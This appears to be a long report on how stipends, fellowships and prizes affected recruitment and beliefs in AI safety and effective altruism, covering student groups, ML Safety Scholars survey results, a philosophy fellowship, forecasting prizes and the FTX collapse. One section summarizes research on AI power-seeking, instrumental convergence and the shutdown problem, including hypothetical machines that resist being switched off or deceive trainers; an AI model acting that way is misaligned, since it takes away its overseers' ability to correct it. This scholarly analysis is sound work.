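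Free food kept the Illinois meetings going but did not make the members believe in AI risk. Most liked EA's other ideas and planned ordinary careers. The organizer took seven members to a conference in Boston, and their opinion of EA may have fallen slightly after they heard more about AI safety. Several then proposed that the movement's funders pay them about $100 an hour for technical projects.

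These students fit neither argument well, since they were not converts and were open about their doubts. The organizer called such people "sympathizers", who would do useful work if the pay was right, and considered this ordinary trade. Some members still felt that they were grifting. The organizer's account of their own position matched Rosenfeld's second premise. They had no firm view on longtermism yet, but had a strong impression that supporting it would be in their material and social interest.

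A former president of Columbia's EA group gave a much less favorable account in 2023. Three months after getting involved, the student went to a conference in San Francisco and then to a retreat, with the flight paid for. Almost everyone there said that AI safety was the most important cause. The student had no time to look up counterarguments and went home convinced, but decided some months later that the conviction had been a mistake. People in EA had approved of the conviction at once and asked for reasons only when the student began to doubt it.

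The student in this story seems to have changed their mind because they were around confident people and wanted to fit in. Money paid for the trip, but the retreat might have had the same effect if the student could have afforded to pay their own way. The former president also acknowledged that facilitators may have less influence than this story suggests, because the people who become most involved often already hold similar views.

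The former president called the pay "outrageous" and reported taking the job no more seriously because of it. The former president argued that most organizers came from wealthy families and would have done the work anyway, so Open Philanthropy should pay only those in need or cut the rate to something like $15 an hour. Other people in the movement noticed a change in who was applying. One trusted new organizers less than the earlier ones, who had often given up money or security for the work. The director of EA Germany replied that such jobs were still hard and paid less than the alternatives.

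Open Philanthropy's surveys of the organizers it funded were more favorable to stipends. They found that, on average, stipends increased organizers' motivation, hours and perceived effectiveness, and that some would not have organized at all without one. This is some evidence that stipends enable people to organize, although the recipients were reporting to their funder on the value of its money. The organizers also said that other students often had a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends, and some organizers were reluctant to mention them.

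Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants after December 2024, a decision it found difficult. It reasoned that students who were already explaining unusual ideas should not also have to defend being paid. It kept stipends for graduate students and continued to pay for AI safety groups' food, events and retreats, while the Centre for Effective Altruism took over funding EA groups. In 2025, Kairos, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, took over funding the AI safety groups, according to its *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. It planned to fund them at similar levels, but to give them a spending card for group expenses instead of paying into organizers' bank accounts.

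### Recruiting with career prospects

Ending stipends does not remove the inducement if students are mainly hoping for careers. In 2022, a former Columbia organizer who by then had a Century Fellowship argued that AI safety groups should openly offer career advancement. The Columbia group's posters inviting people to talk about AI had attracted applicants, but not talented machine learning students. The organizer thought those students would rather build their careers than sit around discussing philosophy.

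The organizer's model was ML @ Berkeley, a student club with about 50 members who each put in 15 hours a week. It paid nobody, not even its organizers, and accepted only about 7% of applicants. Members worked with other ambitious students on projects that often led to published papers. A group at the University of Southern California was trying something similar for AI safety, combining technical projects with an introduction to extinction risk. It attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in its first semester. Both examples suggest that career prospects can attract people whom a few hundred dollars would not, though neither shows what the students came to believe.

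An organizer in Oxford worried that machine learning students were so eager for research projects that a group offering them to newcomers might fill up with people who wanted to make AI more powerful and had little interest in making it safe. Oxford therefore offered its projects after a reading course on AI safety, partly to find out who was motivated by the problem. The Columbia organizer proposed a more technical course instead, and thought it would be easy to see how much participants cared about the risk and to consider that when choosing among them.

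A reading course used in this way both teaches students and selects them for the research projects. If the selection works, most students who reach the projects already care about AI risk, so their opinions afterwards are weak evidence of what the projects did. But the selection also gives students who badly want a research place a reason to finish the course worried about AI, or at least to appear worried.

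## ML Safety Scholars, a paid summer course for undergraduates, 2022

In summer 2022, the Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week online course in machine learning and AI safety that offered undergraduates a stipend of $4,500 each. The FTX Future Fund's regranting program funded the course with a $490,000 grant for up to 100 students. At the end, the center surveyed every graduate about the stipend and their views on AI risk, which provides more quantitative evidence than the impressions available from Penn's reading group.

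Much of the course was ordinary technical training. The plan was two weeks on machine learning, three on deep learning, three on ML safety and then a final project. The first five weeks used university lectures that were already free online, to which the center added teaching assistants, deadlines, discussion sections and the stipend. According to Woodside, who managed the course and wrote the center's account of it, the deep learning material was so hard that students gave about two weeks to safety instead of three, and the course ran to ten weeks. But the case for worrying about AI wasn't confined to those two weeks. Every week included some non-technical reading, such as Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

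### A modest rate for full-time work

In *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, TW123, Dan H and colleagues (2022) promised to pay the stipend on completion and estimated the workload at 30–40 hours a week. That works out to $12.50–17 an hour, less than the roughly $21 at Penn. The Penn organizer who worried that a stipend of around $5,000 would attract people who only wanted money was imagining that sum for 24 hours of reading. The center offered nearly as much for 270–360 hours of mathematics, programming and essays.

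Students had to pass all but two of the assignments, usually with a mark of at least 70%, though they could resubmit. Those who skipped the final project received $500 less. None of these requirements depended on what a student concluded about AI risk. For each research paper they read, students had to name a non-trivial weakness as well as a strength.

The center deliberately kept the stipend modest. The stipend roughly matched summer research grants for undergraduates and what the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, had previously paid. Woodside thought students who could already do research should mostly be doing it, and a generous stipend might have tempted them into a beginners' course instead. The center also hoped to support students who couldn't go a summer without income, without attracting many who came mainly for the money.

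In the final survey, 78% of graduates thought the stipend was about the right size, though Woodside pointed out that they had all chosen the course knowing what it paid. Woodside would set the stipend slightly higher another time. The course might also have been able to pay less, since alumni of MATS, a research program, later said they would have taken part in that program for less.

Payment on completion is awkward for someone like Ines, who has rent due in July. But Woodside refers to graduates' "final stipends", so the center may have paid part of the money earlier.

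### Who applied and who got in

The center advertised on the EA Forum, on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI risk, and through EA's online courses and local groups. Word of mouth also brought in some applicants who, Woodside thought, rarely used these channels. The course started on June 20, but applications didn't open until early May, by which time many students had made other plans. Students with well-paid internships lined up probably didn't apply, so the stipend may have mattered more to the applicants than it would have to undergraduates in general.

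*Summer 2022 ML Safety Scholars Application* asked applicants which AI safety books they had read and whether they had completed a reading group, with the reassurance "We don't expect you to have any at all!" It also asked why they wanted to take part and what involvement they had had with EA. It did not ask how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was or how much they thought preventing one mattered, although the application would have been the easiest point to find out who was already convinced.

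More than 450 people applied and the center admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. About 90% of the graduates had had some contact with EA or AI safety before the course, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed a reading group on it. Such contact doesn't always persuade people, and most of the EA members at Illinois stayed unconvinced about AI despite plenty of contact with the movement. Still, very few of the graduates can have been like Tom, who had never thought about the subject until he saw a poster offering money.

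### What the stipend did

Most graduates said they would not have done the course without the stipend. Five said the stipend was their main motive. Nearly all said they wanted to learn about ML safety in particular. Woodside concluded that the center had graduated more than 30 motivated students who "otherwise couldn't have done the program", and considered the five who came mainly for money a minor drawback by comparison.

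This looks mostly like enabling, though students who would not have come unpaid were not necessarily unable to. A student who would otherwise have worked in a warehouse, one who turned down a better-paid software job, and one with savings who would otherwise have traveled could all truthfully say they would not have come unpaid. All three might have been curious about AI safety for years, but only the first could not have afforded to come. The stipend therefore probably enabled somewhat fewer students, in the strict sense, than Woodside's 30 or more. Asking students what they would have done instead would have shown how many.

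The five who came mainly for the stipend are the most likely cases of attraction, although they may have had other motives too. Free training in machine learning may have attracted others, because most of what the course taught would be useful to any technology company. The graduates said they were interested in safety, which is evidence against this, but they said so after ten weeks on a course about safety, and some may have become interested during it.

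Some students left despite the stipend, and some of them gave more than one reason. Thirteen cited personal, family or health problems, 12 wanted to spend their time on other things, and eight found the work harder or longer than they had expected. Many had ticked a box confirming that they were free for 30–40 hours a week but had assumed the center was exaggerating the time required. Among those who finished, 47% reported working more than 30 hours a week and 78% more than 20.

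The stipend probably helped to retain some of them, but not in the way that worried Penn's organizer. One graduate was grateful for "incentives for doing useful work which one might otherwise find tedious, like summarising papers". This graduate wanted to learn the material and was glad of a reason to keep at it, whereas the bored readers at Penn had already decided they didn't care.

### How many changed their minds

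Of the 63 graduates, 44 (70%) said the course had made AI safety seem a more important problem to them, and one said it had made it seem less important. The other 18 presumably saw no change.

The 41 dropouts did not take this survey. The share of all 104 entrants who came to think AI safety more important could therefore be anywhere from 42% (44 people), if no dropouts did, to 82% (85 people), if all of them did. The true share is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because people who left early read less, and four of them never submitted the first assignment. If dropouts changed their views this way half as often as graduates, the share would be about 56%.

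Besides the five graduates who came for the money, Woodside identified and expelled at least two entrants who seemed to have no interest in the content. This brings the known cases to at least seven. The main motives of the other 39 dropouts are unknown.

| | Graduates | Lowest share of entrants | Highest share of entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came to think AI safety more important | 44 of 63 (70%) | 42% | 82% |
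| Came mainly for the stipend | 5 of 63 (8%) | 7% | 44% |

These limits rely on the graduates' answers being accurate. They also don't account for the higher dropout rate among women, which might matter. Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's (80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12), and 78% of the graduates were men.

A student could report finding AI safety more important without having adopted the AI risk view that summer. Someone who already planned a career in the field could give this answer after reading Carlsmith and feeling surer, and so could someone who went from thinking the subject silly to thinking it only overrated. A question like the center's would have counted many people in the Harvard audience as having moved, although nearly all of them had agreed before the talk that extinction risk should be a priority.

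Of the 44 graduates who came to think AI safety more important, at most seven had no previous contact with EA or AI safety, since only about six or seven of all graduates had none. At least 22 of the 44 had read a book on AI safety, since only about a third of all graduates, 21 or 22 people, had not. Only five graduates came mainly for the money, so at least 39 of the 44 had, by their own account, some other main reason for attending.

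The stipend nevertheless helped to bring about some of these changes by getting students onto a course whose arguments they found persuasive. Most of the 63 graduates, so at least 32, would not have come unpaid. Only 19 did not report greater concern about AI. Even if all 19 were among those 32, the other 13 both needed the stipend and left more concerned. Some might have met the same arguments elsewhere within a year or two, given how many already moved in EA circles.

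### How far to trust the answers

To keep responses anonymous, the center had graduates fill in a questionnaire without their names, then confirm on a separate, named form that they had done so. Only the second form was a condition of payment. Every graduate responded, so the results were not skewed by satisfied graduates being more likely to reply.

But they were all answering an organization that still owed them money. A cautious student could also have reasoned that details such as gender, year of study and region would identify some of the 63 people. The center published a list of the graduates, and Woodside described each of them as potentially a great candidate for an entry-level job in AI safety, which gave anyone hoping for such a job a reason to seem keen.

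The respondents don't seem to have flattered the center much. Five admitted that they had come mainly for the money. Graduates complained that other students kept their cameras off in discussion sections, and some said the course had reduced their desire to do AI safety research. So outright pretence probably explains few of the 44 answers. But anonymity wouldn't change the answers of a student like Daniel, because he believes what he writes.

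The career answers could help detect people like him. If the hope of a job produced much of the new concern about AI, students who decided during the course that they did not want the job should have become concerned less often than the rest. If they became concerned just as often, the arguments are a better explanation. Students answered both questions in the same anonymous questionnaire, so the center could have compared the answers, but Woodside reported only the separate results. Woodside did not treat the loss of interest as a failure, because many students were using the course to find out whether the work suited them.

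Anonymity also prevented the center from checking whether newcomers to AI safety changed more than other students. The application forms showed who had read about the subject before, but the center could not match them to the final answers. If students had put the same private code on both, the center could have matched them without learning names. Woodside tested whether gender, year of study or region predicted who came to think AI safety more important, and found no significant relationship. With so few people, the test could have detected only large differences.

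There was also no comparison group. Graduates had to judge for themselves whether the course had changed their view, in a summer when AI image generators such as Midjourney were first reaching the public. The 350 or so applicants the center turned down would have made a good comparison. They had wanted the same course at the same time, and those who narrowly missed a place would have been much like those who narrowly got in. Some may have followed the syllabus unpaid. One rejected applicant wrote in June to ask for the homework and the safety lectures, and Woodside replied with a link to a document where the center would post them. Brief surveys of the rejected applicants in June and September would have made the 44 far more informative.

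The choice of readings and speakers may also account for much of the 44-to-one ratio. Woodside later thought the course should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk, such as those of Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts. The guest speakers included Carlsmith, the center's director Dan Hendrycks, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, all of whom took the danger seriously. Students practiced finding weaknesses in individual papers, which is useful but doesn't replace hearing an able critic argue that the whole worry is misplaced.

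### Cheating

The center suspected 19 students of plagiarizing assignments, nearly one in five of those who started. At least two appeared to have enrolled intending to copy everything, and they are the clearest examples in this case of students who came for the money. Woodside presumed that they would not have done this without the offer of a stipend, which neither received.

The other 17 are harder to interpret. Students who were struggling plagiarized more, and Woodside blamed the center's rules for some of it. The course began without a clear policy on plagiarism, and at least one student seemed not to know what counted as copying in a programming assignment. The center was also slow to grant extensions, so a student who had fallen behind could drop out, ask for an exception to the rules or cheat. Dropping out meant losing the $4,500 stipend. Someone who joined out of real interest in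 AI safety could easily have copied an assignment in week five to keep the money. Such copying would show that the stipend affected the student's honesty, but not that it was why the student joined.

Woodside had not expected people from EA to cheat, and later considered this naive. There was no significant relationship between cheating and having a background in EA, but this was a weak test because the center had admitted only a small group without that background. If that group had ten members, about five would have had to plagiarize, against 14 of the other 94, for the difference to be significant by the usual standard. The result still gives funders no reason to think that choosing people from within the movement protects them from cheats.

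Checking students' work was more useful because it caught the two who wanted to be paid without doing the assignments, and would have caught them whatever they had written about EA on their applications. It could not identify students who did all the assignments honestly but had no interest in AI safety. A funder might not mind paying such students, since they at least learned some machine learning, but would be wrong to count them as AI safety recruits.

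### No second summer

Woodside planned a survey for spring 2023 of what graduates were doing, which he called "the real test." No results seem to have appeared. The Center for AI Safety's review of its year, *AISN #28* (2023), covers its newer courses but does not mention what the scholars went on to do.

Even a good count of participants who went on to careers in AI safety would not have shown how many did so because of the course. The organizers of a different 2022 course, on AI alignment, found that 123 of their participants were working roughly full-time on AI safety two years later, up from 18 at the start. They estimated that only 20 of the 123 would not have been doing this work without the course.

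The closest thing to a later evaluation of ML Safety Scholars is a model built for the center and described in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* in July 2023. Its unit is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic about as relevant to safety as making AI models robust to inputs designed to fool them. Later work counts for less. In the model, the summer course produces 6.4 such years on a budget of $330,000, or 19 per million dollars. Stipends for undergraduates who had already found safety research to do produce 340 per million.

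The figure is low mainly because of an assumption that the course made relatively little difference to how relevant its participants' later research would be. That could be true if most of the students were already heading toward AI safety, or if the arguments impressed them but they then did something else. The inputs were first-pass guesses, most of them made after "a short moment of thought", so the model is better evidence of what the center and its advisers believed a year later than of what the students did. It does suggest that the center and its advisers were less impressed by the 44 survey answers than a reader might be.

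In May 2023 Woodside confirmed that the course would not run that year. FTX, which had funded it, had collapsed the previous November. The course's shorter and lower-paid successor, Introduction to ML Safety, had already started in the autumn of 2022. For that first round, the Center for AI Safety would pay only people eligible to work in the United States, a rule that might have excluded nearly half of the summer's graduates.

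By the end of 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* listed "a small stipend" for Introduction to ML Safety and $2,000 scholarships for undergraduates and master's students who had found a mentor for ML safety research. The scholarships are unlikely to attract anyone like Tom, because students have to be interested enough to find a mentor before they can get any money.

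## Paying philosophers and critics to work on AI risk, 2022–2023

In September 2022, just after ML Safety Scholars ended, the Center for AI Safety began recruiting philosophers. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered a $60,000 grant, plus student fees and a housing stipend, for full-time research from January to August 2023. Over seven months, the grant alone comes to about $50 an hour, three or four times the rate of the summer course. Unlike the undergraduates, who left little more than questionnaire answers, the philosophers published papers under their own names, so anyone can read what they argued while the center was paying them.

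A funder can pay people to work on a question whatever answer they reach, or pay them to agree with a particular answer. A fellowship meant only to buy attention to a question may also buy agreement by accident if fellows suspect, rightly or wrongly, that alarming papers lead to more grants.

### The fellows

The Center for AI Safety thought that many of the field's concepts were still vague and that philosophers were well suited to clarifying them. It also wanted more academic philosophers to take up the subject. The center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* states that the fellows' job was to "critique and build on" existing work. Nine of the fellowship's 13 guest speakers were philosophers or ethicists, including Shelly Kagan and L. A. Paul, and the other four were AI researchers.

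The center at first looked mainly for doctoral students and recent graduates, but according to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, it also supported professors. It doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or how it chose among them. It may have preferred applicants who were already worried about AI, or ones who would make good critics.

About a dozen philosophers took part. J. Dmitri Gallow and Simon Goldstein worked at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy in Australia, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini was an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark. Elliott Thornley had recently finished a doctorate at Oxford and had published mainly on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Thornley also wrote a paper with Carl Shulman on what governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, so the subject may not have been entirely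 new.

Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. Twelve grants of $60,000 would have used about half of it.

### Would almost any machine want power?

Gallow examined one of the best-known arguments for the AI risk view. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. He also argued that resources, self-improvement and survival would help it reach nearly any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might therefore compete with people for everything they need.

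Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, pointed out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. To predict what a machine will do, one has to know its alternatives and what it would have to give up for each.

Gallow then used decision theory to see how much of the machine's behavior one could predict without knowing its goals. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigned a random number to each way the world might turn out, representing how much Sia wants it. He asked whether, for any of Sia's *n* possible actions, there was a better than one in *n* chance that she would choose it.

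Gallow found that Sia, an agent with random desires, tends to favor choices that allow more choices later. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With five prizes, the first is her favorite only one time in five, so she waits on the first day four times in five. She also tends to favor acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions she tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom had expected.

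But wanting more choices can lead Sia to risk her survival. In Gallow's example, she can either stop safely, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Playing can lead to more choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to stop. Gallow also found no general bias toward gaining resources or improving her own intelligence. He concluded that the biases he did find "at best weakly support" Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

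Gallow criticized one argument and did not claim that advanced AI would be safe. He assumed for the sake of argument that a machine's desires would be random, although he thought it reasonable to expect a machine trained for a task to want to do that task. He also acknowledged that a machine inclined to preserve its desires might not let people shut it down to change them.

Philosophers have since taken up the question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports Gallow's view that the argument needs more substantial assumptions about what the machines are like. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the kind that most worried Bostrom.

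### Language agents and the off switch

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents, a new kind of AI, had made catastrophe less likely. These programs repeatedly call a language model to make plans and carry them out. They store their goals in ordinary language, and people can predict their behavior much as they predict one another's, from what the programs appear to want and believe.

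The two philosophers thought this helped with three problems. Designers can state a goal in words, which reduces the need for a numerical reward that may measure the wrong thing. An agent with a written goal is less likely to have picked up a different one in training. And people can read its plans, whereas the inner workings of a neural network are very hard to interpret. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concluded that the rise of language agents should reduce estimates of the risk of losing control of advanced AI by roughly a factor of ten.

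The argument depends on the underlying language model doing what the written plan describes. One reader asked whether that model would be secure against attacks, and how the world would get from useful language agents to lasting safety. Kirk-Giannini later told another critic that the claim covered only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI, not malicious use of AI to cause harm.

Thornley, one of the fellows, treated the possible loss of control over AI as a design problem. The shutdown problem, which is central to the field, is how to build a capable agent that lets people switch it off and tries neither to prevent nor to cause its own shutdown. In October 2023 Thornley released a draft, *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, on why such an agent is hard to design. An earlier draft, *There are No Coherence Theorems*, criticized a line of reasoning popular among people worried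 about AI.

### Attention without a required answer

The fellowship clearly got philosophers working on AI risk. An organizer told prospective applicants that fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. By the end of 2023, the Center for AI Safety counted 21 papers, three workshops and a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, which had received more than 30 submissions. Kirk-Giannini edited the issue with Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. Fellows also received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual researchers. Some of the interest in AI risk lasted. The University of Oxford lists Thornley as a research fellow at its Global Priorities Institute from 2023, and *AI Philosophy*, a list of research projects, later included Thornley's work on decision theory.

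There is much less sign that the center paid for agreement. It listed Gallow's draft and the language-agent paper on its own website, and Gallow thanked Hendrycks for feedback. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, another fellow, Sharadin, also questioned what Bostrom's argument requires. It would be surprising for several fellows to write such papers if they thought that only alarming conclusions would please the center.

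The papers are weaker evidence of what the fellows believed. Philosophers advance their careers by finding faults in well-known arguments, and a paper that merely agreed with Bostrom would have been hard to publish. A fellow could find one argument weak and still hold the AI risk view for other reasons. While he was a fellow, Sharadin also published an opinion article arguing that most AI research shouldn't be publicly released, which suggests he was still worried. Without a survey from before January 2023, there is no way to tell how many fellows arrived with such concerns and how many developed them during the fellowship.

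Even the optimistic papers treated AI risk as worth more study. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, for example, wanted further research on language agents to be a priority. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a philosopher writing about colleagues funded by AI companies observes that a literature can be skewed even if every article in it is sound, because funders influence which questions researchers ask. The same could happen with a nonprofit's money, since a dozen philosophers paid to write about AI catastrophe will produce more papers on it than a dozen who choose their own subjects.

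Several fellows already had academic posts, which may have protected their independence because their prospects did not depend on pleasing people in AI safety. But such posts can disappear. Gallow's paper refers to "the late Dianoia Institute", which had employed both him and Goldstein.

### A prize for changing the funder's mind

The month the center announced its fellowship, the FTX Future Fund offered much larger sums to people who could show that its views on AI were wrong. Nick Beckstead of the fund published his own probabilities about AGI and the changes to them that would earn a prize. AGI here meant, roughly, AI that could replace human workers in any job at low cost.

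| Question | Beckstead's estimate | Change needed for $500,000 | Change needed for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future? | 15% | to 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | to 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | to 30% | none offered |

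The fund rewarded arguments that moved its estimates in either direction, but skeptics had the easier task on the first question. Lowering the estimate from 15% to 3% meant dividing the odds by about six, while raising it to 75% meant multiplying them by 17. The fund also offered $200,000 each for the best standard account of a question and the best critique of its position, even if neither changed its estimates much. It promised at least six prizes of $15,000 or more.

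Paying people to disagree can distort their judgment, just as paying them to agree can. Someone like Daniel now had a reason to be less critical of objections to AI risk. The fund acknowledged that the prize might encourage people to hold views different from its own, but thought this was hard to avoid.

The fund was also judging whether its own spending had been a mistake. Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had put tens of millions of dollars into the field would admit they had been wrong, so the fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) to review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund should have given an entry one of the largest prizes but had not, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

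The prize drew work from both sides of the debate over AI risk. Entries on the *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page include counterarguments by Katja Grace, a skeptical essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, and a piece by Steven Byrnes on what it would take to defend the world against AI that had escaped control.

Then FTX collapsed in November, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay. Arel (2022) reported in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* having already spent a couple of weeks on research and planned five more. A stipend would have paid for at least some of that time, but a prize leaves the risk with the entrant, so it favors people who can afford to work unpaid.

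### Open Philanthropy's contest

Within two weeks, Open Philanthropy offered a smaller replacement contest, partly so that work already done would not go to waste. In the comments on Schukraft (2022), *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, one entrant to the original competition said they would have been extremely unlikely to write their essay without the prize or some other financial incentive. The prize therefore drew extra attention from someone already in the field, who had a part-time AI safety grant and took time away from unrelated business to write the essay. The same entrant had noticed that a prize for new ideas gives people a reason to withhold information until they enter.

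Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Entrants had to estimate either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that losing control of AGI would cause a catastrophe. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the marks and clarifying concepts for 33%. The judges were anonymous employees, some from the team that worked on global health. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe already ranged from about 5% to 50%, so an alarming essay could have changed some judges' estimates as much as a reassuring one.

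Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. Three authors shared one first prize for arguing that interest rates should rise if investors think advanced AI is near, because people who expect either extinction or enormous wealth have less reason to save. Rates had not risen in this way, so the three concluded that either advanced AI was further off or the markets were wrong. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human abilities grew suddenly for reasons specific to evolution, so their growth is not evidence that AI's abilities will jump in the same way.

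The other four winners addressed the size of the risk. David Wheaton put the chance that AI would deceive its trainers by default at under 1%, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Zach Freitas-Groff used comparable cases to estimate the risk, and Alex Bates recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute also received $75,000 from Open Philanthropy for a forecasting tournament that the funder considered the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views.

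Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had entered their essay on language agents but did not win a prize. Their tenfold reduction would have lowered Beckstead's 15% to 1.5%, well under the threshold for the $1.5 million prize, but that prize no longer existed.

Schukraft agreed that the winners were more skeptical about AI risk than the judges, and said this was unsurprising because the contest sought the best challenges to the funder's views. The awards show that a writer could win money from Open Philanthropy by arguing against its position. But Schukraft also said that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", and that some essays had been rewarded for clearly stating a conclusion the judges rejected.

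Several readers thought the judges had chosen badly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and regretted not entering it. Others objected that Bates had treated the steps toward catastrophe as independent. If the critics were right, the judges had good reason not to change their minds much. But people who had spent years funding work on AI risk might also have been slow to accept a good argument against it. A second panel from outside the organization, like the one the Future Fund had planned, could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

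## The collapse of FTX and the shortage of grants, 2022–2023

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the staff of its Future Fund resigned the same day. They warned that they probably could not honor the fund's commitments, which included grants to students, researchers and people changing careers, as well as the prizes for arguments about AI risk.

The collapse was close to a natural experiment on whether money draws people into AI safety. FTX failed because of a fraud on its customers, which had no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but its failure made stipends and career prospects much scarcer. If money had been the main thing drawing people into the field, interest should have fallen.

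### How much money disappeared

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, in its first four months. Of these, 76 were for artificial intelligence and totaled about $20 million, or 15% of the money. By August the fund had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, although it may never have paid some of those grants.

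*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cited a much larger figure from the New York Times, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of this went to one company, Anthropic, and did not fund stipends for students.

The Future Fund spent only a small part of its budget on the grants that mattered most to individuals. It made more than 30 grants of $1,450 to $175,000 to people developing skills or changing careers, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety. Its 119 grants under $50,000 totaled about $2 million, less than 2% of what it had spent.

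This money was harder to get through the fund's open call than through the people who gave grants on its behalf. The open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. By April 2022 more than 100 people had budgets to give away for the fund, which usually approved their choices within 72 hours. One of them read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to support the student's work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within a day, in time for the student to turn down a law firm. The grant changed the career of someone who was already writing about the subject.

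Other funders replaced only part of what FTX had provided. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a July 2023 post, put Open Philanthropy's 2022 AI safety grants at over $70 million and the Long-Term Future Fund's at about $5 million. Adding the Future Fund's $32 million brings the 2022 total to at least $107 million. For 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The 2023 total of about $80 million is a quarter lower than in 2022, and the true fall was larger because the 2022 total leaves out Tallinn's fund. Yearly totals are a rough guide because Open Philanthropy often makes grants that recipients spend over several years.

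Expected funding fell much further than actual spending. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the loss, relative to what people had expected a year earlier, at several hundred million dollars a year across all causes concerned with the long-run future. A student choosing a career in 2022 had reason to care more about that expected money than about the $32 million already spent. If career prospects were shaping beliefs, the fall in expected funding was a large change in the incentive.

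### Grantees left without money

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. He had won a Future Fund grant of $158,000 for his fees and living costs, but the money hadn't arrived when FTX failed. According to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), his college gave him until January 31 to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked the university to put his place on hold and left on February 1.

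Kettnaker's case also shows that a departure is weak evidence about motives. If a stipend ends, Ines has to go back to the warehouse because she can't pay her rent, and Tom goes home because he came for the money. The records would list both as people who left when the pay stopped. Afterwards, Ines would keep reading in the evenings and apply somewhere else, while Tom would forget the subject unless he had come to accept the arguments by then.

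Grantees who had already received their money worried instead that they might have to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order people to return payments they received in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing, which put grants from mid-August onward at risk. In February 2023, FTX asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and said it might sue those who did not. It did not mention the Future Fund specifically.

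One student with a grant of more than $150,000 told Reuters that they were trying to return it. The student believed that hundreds of others had received between $10,000 and $50,000. A bankruptcy lawyer had heard from about a dozen grantees with $100,000 to $2 million each, and none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand for repayment. But FTX had two years to file claims, so a cautious student could not rely on a stipend already in the bank. Some organizations also left their FTX money unspent in case they had to repay it.

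Open Philanthropy invited grantees affected by the collapse to apply for replacement funding. It eventually recommended $753,162 in career transition grants for individuals and supported organizations separately. At $35,000 each, about the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund at the time, this would have paid for about 22 people. The Future Fund had made more than 50 grants for study and career changes by June 2022, though many of those recipients already had their money and did not need replacement funding.

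### A higher bar at the Long-Term Future Fund

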